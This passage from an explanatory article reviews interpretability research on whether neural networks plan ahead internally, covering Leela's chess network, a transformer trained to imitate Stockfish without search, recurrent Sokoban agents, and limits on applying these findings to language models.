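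The late layers seem to favour safe moves. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles require a sacrifice, and in 68% of them Leela played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations in layer 13 so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same change, it solved about a third of the puzzles in another set, none of which any layer had got right. The change may therefore do more than restore lost solutions, perhaps by favouring the aggressive moves that tend to solve puzzles.

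Leela's training objective doesn't explain the mistakes, because the network learns to match the results of a tree search, and on the forgotten puzzles that search put 93% of its weight on the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that Leela learned a preference for safety that suits ordinary games but causes mistakes in rare positions. A wrong move is therefore weak evidence that a network didn't look ahead.

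### Grandmaster chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters and 16 layers to imitate Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches through possible continuations. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move, estimating the player's chance of winning after it, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. The transformer learned to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To choose a move, the software runs the network once for every legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

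The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. They also held a tournament between engines, with these results:

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
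|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's policy network, no search | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with tree search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Only 1.3% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the transformer's training data, so it is not just recalling stored moves. There are two other ways to explain its strength.

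One explanation is that training compressed the results of Stockfish's search into patterns. The network would recognise a good position without working out what happens next, as a strong player often does at a glance. Stockfish had already done the searching, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years. The other explanation is that the network learned to compute some moves ahead within its layers because this helped it predict Stockfish's evaluations of unfamiliar positions.

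Ruoss and colleagues describe their result as a distilled approximation of Stockfish's algorithm, a description that fits either explanation. They also varied the number of layers in smaller networks while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% again with 32. Look-ahead would benefit from more layers, but many other computations would too.

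The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves have a predicted chance of winning near 100%, it may play toward one checkmate on one turn and a different one on the next, because it has no memory of its earlier choices. The researchers had Stockfish choose the move in such cases. This shows that the network doesn't keep a plan between turns, but it might still look ahead from scratch on each turn.

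Leela shows that the two explanations are compatible. It too learned from the results of a search that used an earlier network, and the experiments show that it uses representations of later moves. So the source of a network's labels isn't enough to tell us how it arrives at its answer. Jenner and colleagues think the transformer trained on Stockfish's labels may have learned something similar, but neither they nor Ruoss and colleagues ran the interventions needed to test this.

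Changing the rules of chess wouldn't show whether a network looks ahead either. A network could look ahead using piece movements fixed in its weights and still fail under new rules, because nobody can tell it what the new rules are.

### Sokoban agents and time to think

This ambiguity doesn't arise for the Sokoban agents, because they learned from rewards and were never trained on the results of a search. They receive a small penalty for each step and rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level. Their network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its internal state over to the next move.

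Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it and from which direction the agent would next enter it. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. To test whether the agent relied on them, they built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They altered the activations to represent the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases in the first set and pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81% in the second. Alterations based on untrained probes worked much less often.

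In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that a probe could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. That is much further than the look-ahead found in Leela, but 50 steps in Sokoban may include long stretches with little to decide.

They then gave the agent extra time by showing it the starting position repeatedly before it could move. Six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, while more than 16 led to a slight drop. The extra steps helped more on harder levels. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target too early when it didn't have them. Bush and colleagues likewise found that the plan became more accurate over five extra steps, or 15 more runs through the layers.

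The agent sometimes gives itself this extra time by walking in a circle before it touches a box. It loses points for each step, but its plan improves faster during these detours than at other times. When the agent had six thinking steps at the start, about three quarters of the early detours disappeared.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues explain how repetition helps in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Certain units hold the planned direction of movement at each square, and the network's weights extend the path to neighbouring squares. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values that travel back along a path and erase its last few steps, so another route can form. When paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

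Running the same weights again therefore lengthens or corrects the plan. A network that ran each layer only once could also use this method, but it would need a copy of these weights in every layer, and its number of layers would limit the length of the path.

Planning in Sokoban doesn't require recurrence, though. Both groups also found evidence of plans in a ResNet, which has none. But a ResNet can't use extra thinking steps, because it only repeats the same calculation when shown the same position again. Extra steps don't always help the recurrent agent either. When the researchers adapted it to larger boards, it failed on zig-zag levels of 16 by 16 squares or more, no matter how many steps it took.

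The two groups at first disagreed about whether the agent searches. Bush and colleagues thought its method resembled a search from both ends, in which the agent evaluates and revises its plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it scores several complete plans and picks the best, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search explicitly. Their 2025 analysis narrowed the disagreement by finding that the agent does build paths from both ends and discard bad ones, but can do this through competition between parts of paths, without scoring each whole plan.

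### From boards to text

A network with a fixed number of layers can look ahead in a single pass, as Leela does. But Jenner and colleagues caution that their results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models.

Language models learn under very different conditions. The labels for the chess networks came from searches, and the Sokoban rewards depend on avoiding mistakes that may only matter many steps later. Both kinds of training strongly favor looking ahead, whereas a network can predict many words of ordinary text without doing so. The games also have a few fixed rules that a network can encode in its weights, and a board provides an obvious place to represent a future move. A language model planning a trip has to draw on far more varied knowledge of the consequences of its actions.

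Ruoss and colleagues included a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, in their comparison. It received the moves of each game as text and solved 66.5% of the puzzles. They didn't examine how it chose its moves, so this result doesn't show that it looked ahead.

The finding about forgotten puzzles may apply more directly to language models. Sandmann and colleagues cite experiments in which the correct answer could be read from a language model's middle layers, but false examples in the prompt led the later layers to override it. A language model that produces a bad plan may similarly have computed a better one in earlier layers and then overridden it.

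The Sokoban agent's detours also roughly resemble written reasoning, since both use extra output to gain computing time. But the agent carries its whole internal state into the next step and runs the same layers on it again, as some looped language models can. An ordinary language model passes only the tokens it has written back to its first layer.
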